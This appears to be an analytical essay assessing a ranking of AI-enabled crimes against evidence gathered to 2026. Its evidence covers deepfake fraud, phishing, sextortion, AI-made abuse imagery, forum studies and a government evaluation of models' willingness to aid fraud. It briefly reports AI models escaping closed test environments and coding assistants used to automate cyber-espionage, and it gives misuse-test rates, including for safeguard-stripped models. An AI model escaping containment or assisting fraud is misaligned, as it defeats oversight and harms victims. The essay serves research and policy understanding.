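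The delegates rated how worrying each crime was rather than how probable. Achievability counted towards the score, but they would not be wrong just because a highly ranked crime never happened. They were also looking ahead to about 2034, and by December 2026 only a little over half of that time had passed.

A full test of the ranking would compare the harm done by all 20 crimes, but nobody has those figures. Criminals hide what they do, and *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) notes that incident reports rarely specify which AI model an offender used. The available evidence can still show whether a high-ranked crime has done serious damage, and whether the delegates underrated or overlooked others.

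### Impersonation

In the best-known case, an employee of the engineering firm Arup authorised a $25 million transfer in 2024 after a video call in which, according to Raza, every other participant was synthetic. Profit had been the lowest of the four ratings that "AI-enabled future crime" gave impersonation, partly because individuals seemed easier to fool than institutions. But the Arup fraudsters needed to fool only one employee to take the firm's money.

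Voice fraud began earlier. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, describe how fraudsters used a cloned voice to persuade the head of a British firm to transfer €220,000 in 2019, the year of the workshop. In 2020 a bank manager in Hong Kong sent $400,000 of a requested $35 million before he realized something was wrong. Raza writes that scams aimed at families, such as a call from a supposed grandchild in trouble, make up a larger share of reported incidents than attacks like the one on Arup. The grandchild call is close to the delegates' example of a fraudster posing as an elderly person's child.

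The total losses are uncertain. Raza cites FBI reports of billions in losses from fraud that used synthetic media, but she bases her comparison on the number of complaints because these losses are hard to separate from losses from ordinary business email fraud.

Experiments suggest that people cannot reliably detect fake speech by ear. Mai, Bray and colleagues, including Lewis Griffin of the original UCL study, tested 529 people in English or Mandarin. Those who heard one clip at a time spotted 73% of the fakes, but they also mistook about a third of the genuine recordings for fakes. Listening to five examples of fake speech beforehand helped only slightly. Unlike a fraudster's victim, the participants also knew that some of the clips were fake.

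In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners thought it was the same person about 80% of the time. Listeners seldom mistook two real people with similar voices for the same person, so they were not just answering yes to every pair. A separate group of 300 heard single clips and recognised only about 61% of the clones as AI, when guessing would have scored 50%.

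The two experiments used different voices and software, so the drop from 73% to 61% does not measure how much the fakes improved. Most of the clips in the second experiment were also short, about five seconds on average, and listeners more easily told real from fake in longer ones. A long phone call might give a victim more chance to notice the fake, though someone who is frightened is unlikely to listen as carefully as a paid volunteer.

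Impersonation has had less effect on politics than many people feared. Raza argues that researchers spent years preparing for fake videos of public figures that would swing elections, while the harm came from intimate images and voice fraud. She found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding any of the major elections of 2024, including those in the United States, India, Indonesia and Britain. Journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users exposed most of the fakes that appeared.

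Raza classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025. Of the 389 that dealt with a specific threat, 71% concerned video of public figures. Another 28.5% concerned audio, but almost all of these tested software on recordings rather than live calls. Only one paper dealt mainly with intimate images that people make of others they know.

These figures have limits. Raza's sample includes few papers from computer security conferences, where some work on intimate images appears. She sorted the papers by keyword rules and did not check a sample by hand. Counting papers is also an imperfect measure of effort, and her evidence of harm comes from public sources that undercount some crimes. She concedes that a later election could be different. Preparation may also have deterred some political fakes, though she finds little evidence that detection software did.

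Her claim about elections also covers only video. Fake audio has come closer to affecting a vote. A recording imitating the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka circulated just before the September 2023 election, during the media's pre-election silence. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in which President Biden's cloned voice told them not to vote in the primary. Barrington and colleagues report that the man who made the Biden recording was paid $150 and used a service that cost as little as $5 a month. The political consultant behind the calls received a $6 million fine.

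Raza's criticism applies only partly to the UCL study, because the delegates had also expected fraudsters to use impersonation. They correctly predicted the technique and some of its victims.

### Phishing, blackmail and fake news

AI can write phishing messages that work on some people. In a trial by Heiding and Lermen, summarised by Mai, Gausen and colleagues, AI-written emails deceived 11% of the older volunteers. The summary gives no success rate for emails written by people, so it doesn't show whether AI-written ones work better. Criminals do seem to be using AI to write such messages. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of underground forums, found that writing the first message to a potential victim was one of the main things AI had changed.

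The evidence on large-scale blackmail is weaker. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that monitors child sexual abuse material online, helps run Report Remove, a service for children who want sexual images of themselves taken down. According to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, the service had received more reports of sexual blackmail by partway through 2026 than in all of 2025, and 95% involved boys. This shows that blackmailers can reach many victims, but not that they used AI to do it. Reports from children about faked or manipulated images of themselves have also passed the 2025 total. A blackmailer could use such an image, but so could a classmate who only wanted to humiliate the victim.

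AI-made political content has reached voters. Raza mentions a video from Indonesia's 2024 election that used AI to recreate the dead dictator Suharto and circulated widely before users and journalists identified it. But the video impersonated one man, whereas the delegates' fake news category was mainly about AI producing written stories in bulk.

There is less evidence about fake news. Hughes and colleagues found that AI had helped people run social media bots. These bots can spread false stories, but they are also used for ordinary spam and fraud. The delegates' main fear, that fake news would change political events or crowd out real reporting, remains hard to test.

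### Driverless vehicles and burglar bots

There appears to be no well-documented case of anyone using a driverless vehicle as a weapon, or of a small autonomous robot letting a burglar into a house. A minor case of either could have escaped notice, but a terrorist attack with a driverless car would have been news around the world.

The absence of burglar bots fits their low ranking. The absence of driverless attacks is harder to interpret, because the delegates rated them highly achievable but were considering the period up to 2034. One likely reason for the delay is that such an attack requires extra skill, as Caldwell and colleagues had pointed out. So far, the delegates seem to have overestimated how attractive the technology would be to terrorists.

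### Crimes that the delegates ranked lower

The delegates placed learning-based cyber attacks at only the fourth of the eight levels because they were unsure that anyone could carry them out. That doubt now looks too strong. Hughes and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that cyber-espionage groups had used AI coding assistants to automate attacks with common hacking tools. The attackers gained scale rather than new techniques, and Hughes and colleagues also cite a rebuttal suggesting that many of the attempts failed.

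Hughes and colleagues also note that a few AI models have escaped from closed environments during pre-release tests. No criminal was directing those models, so this is not the crime that the delegates rated. But the espionage cases alone suggest that the technical obstacle is smaller than the delegates thought, and learning-based attacks probably deserve a higher achievability rating today.

Forgery ranked last, but the category included music as well as paintings, and AI-made music has since featured in a large alleged fraud. In September 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged a musician, Michael Smith, with using AI to create hundreds of thousands of songs and using automated accounts to stream them billions of times. They alleged that he collected more than $10 million in royalties. The alleged deception mainly involved faking listeners rather than authorship, so it is not quite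 the crime the delegates had in mind. But it suggests that AI-made music can be far more profitable to fraudsters than forgery's last place implied.

The delegates may also have underrated bias exploitation, which they placed in the sixth level and which includes manipulating search results. Hughes and colleagues found that AI mainly affected crimes that were already highly automated, such as search-engine fraud, social media bots and some romance scams. "AI-enabled future crime" had predicted that AI would make such manipulation easier to carry out and harder to counter. The evidence from the forums suggests that AI has changed it more than many of the crimes ranked above it.

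### The missing category: sexual images

None of the 20 crimes covers AI-made sexual images of children or non-consenting adults. The closest are impersonation and large-scale blackmail. However, the study describes impersonation in terms of fraud and damaged reputations, and an image of an entirely invented child does not impersonate anyone. Blackmailers aim to extract something from their victims, so neither category covers people who make sexual images for their own use or to humiliate someone.

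Deepfake pornography already existed when the delegates met, so they could have considered it. Raza traces the word "deepfake" to a Reddit user who released face-swapped videos, mostly placing celebrities in pornography, in late 2017, more than a year before the workshop. "AI-enabled future crime" lists sexual gratification among the motives for crime but has no category based on it. The paper does not explain the omission. Perhaps the delegates overlooked the subject more easily because they prioritized threats to society over harm to individuals.

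The IWF's counts show how quickly the problem has changed:

| AI-generated child sexual abuse material assessed by the IWF | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | No figure |
| Still images | About 7,000 | About 4,600 | 6,310 |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | No figure |

The video figures come from the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, and the report counts from its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The still-image figures for 2024 and 2025 are each year's combined total of images and videos minus the videos. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) gives a combined total of 8,029 for 2025, up 14% on 2024. The number for 2026 comes from *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), a report by the news site bdnews24.com.

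The number of AI videos rose more than 260-fold in a year, partly because it started from almost nothing. The IWF first encountered such videos in early 2024, when the tools were still crude. The number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, then rose again, and the total for the first half of 2026 exceeded that for all of 2025. These figures depend on what people report and what the IWF's analysts find, so they don't measure how much material exists. AI videos made up only about 5% of the criminal videos the IWF assessed in 2025, but they were more severe on average. The most serious legal category included 65% of them, compared with 43% of the other videos. Some AI videos show real, identifiable victims in new scenes of abuse.

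Much of the harm to older children comes from other children. In 2024 South Korea discovered that pupils had been making and sharing sexual deepfakes of classmates and teachers. Raza reports that the scandal involved more than 500 schools and that over 80% of the identified suspects were minors. She puts the number of victims in the thousands, but the education ministry had counted 799 students and 31 teachers that year as of October, according to a *Korea Times* report she cites.

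Adults are victims too. In early 2026, people used the image generator in Grok, the AI system built into the social network X, to make sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent. Hughes and colleagues contrast this with abuse that requires specialist skill, because Grok's users could make the images without modifying the product.

Nobody can know where the delegates would have ranked this crime. They might have marked it down for harming one person at a time, as they did with stalking. But the images are now easy to make and hard to remove once they spread, and Raza considers intimate images the largest category of deepfake harm by number of victims. Omitting the crime was a more serious failure than misplacing any single crime, because someone using the ranking to set priorities would not have seen the problem.

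### Evidence that criminals have been slow to adopt AI

Other research suggests that AI has changed ordinary cybercrime less than people might expect from the ranking. Hughes and colleagues selected 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI from a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts on underground forums and chat channels. The discussions dated from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025, and the researchers used software to group them by topic. The researchers then read a sample of about 3,200, and one researcher read more than 20,000 others.

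They found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption. Skilled offenders used it much as legitimate programmers do, to check for errors and write routine code. Beginners mostly found ready-made scripts more useful than AI, and they valued other hackers' company as well as their instruction. Discussion of voice cloning stayed low and steady. Sellers advertised special AI systems for criminals, but buyers wrote very little about whether these were useful. Some of these systems may have been snake oil, which is one of the crimes on UCL's list.

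Forum discussions are incomplete evidence of AI-enabled crime. Hughes and colleagues did not study organised crime groups or governments, and a fraudster with a profitable new method has good reason not to post about it. Hacking forums are also a poor source on children who make fake images of their classmates. The main sample ends in December 2025, but the researchers later collected discussions up to July 2026 and found that mentions of Anthropic's Claude rose rapidly early in 2026.

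The British government's AI Security Institute tested what AI systems would do for a fraudster. Mai, Gausen and colleagues asked 14 models for help with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company executives. Law enforcement and policy experts checked the scenarios, which followed each crime from planning to avoiding detection. The team ran 20,088 evaluations and used another AI model to grade every response from 1 to 6 for how usable it was and, separately, for how much it added beyond a web search.

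In 88.5% of cases the model refused, failed to answer or gave only generic information that a criminal could not use directly. About 5.6% of responses contained material that was ready to use or better. The share was 22.5% for models altered to remove their safeguards. Larger and newer models were not consistently more helpful to a fraudster, so the researchers concluded that safety training mattered more than ability.

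That result is reassuring about the models tested, but even the newest, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4, dated from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones to replace them. The researchers also made only basic attempts to get round the safeguards, and they relied on experts' judgement of what a web search would find instead of testing this directly. *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, from the AI Security Institute, points out that the test covered only text. It therefore did not assess cloned voices or fake video, the tools of the crime that the delegates ranked first.
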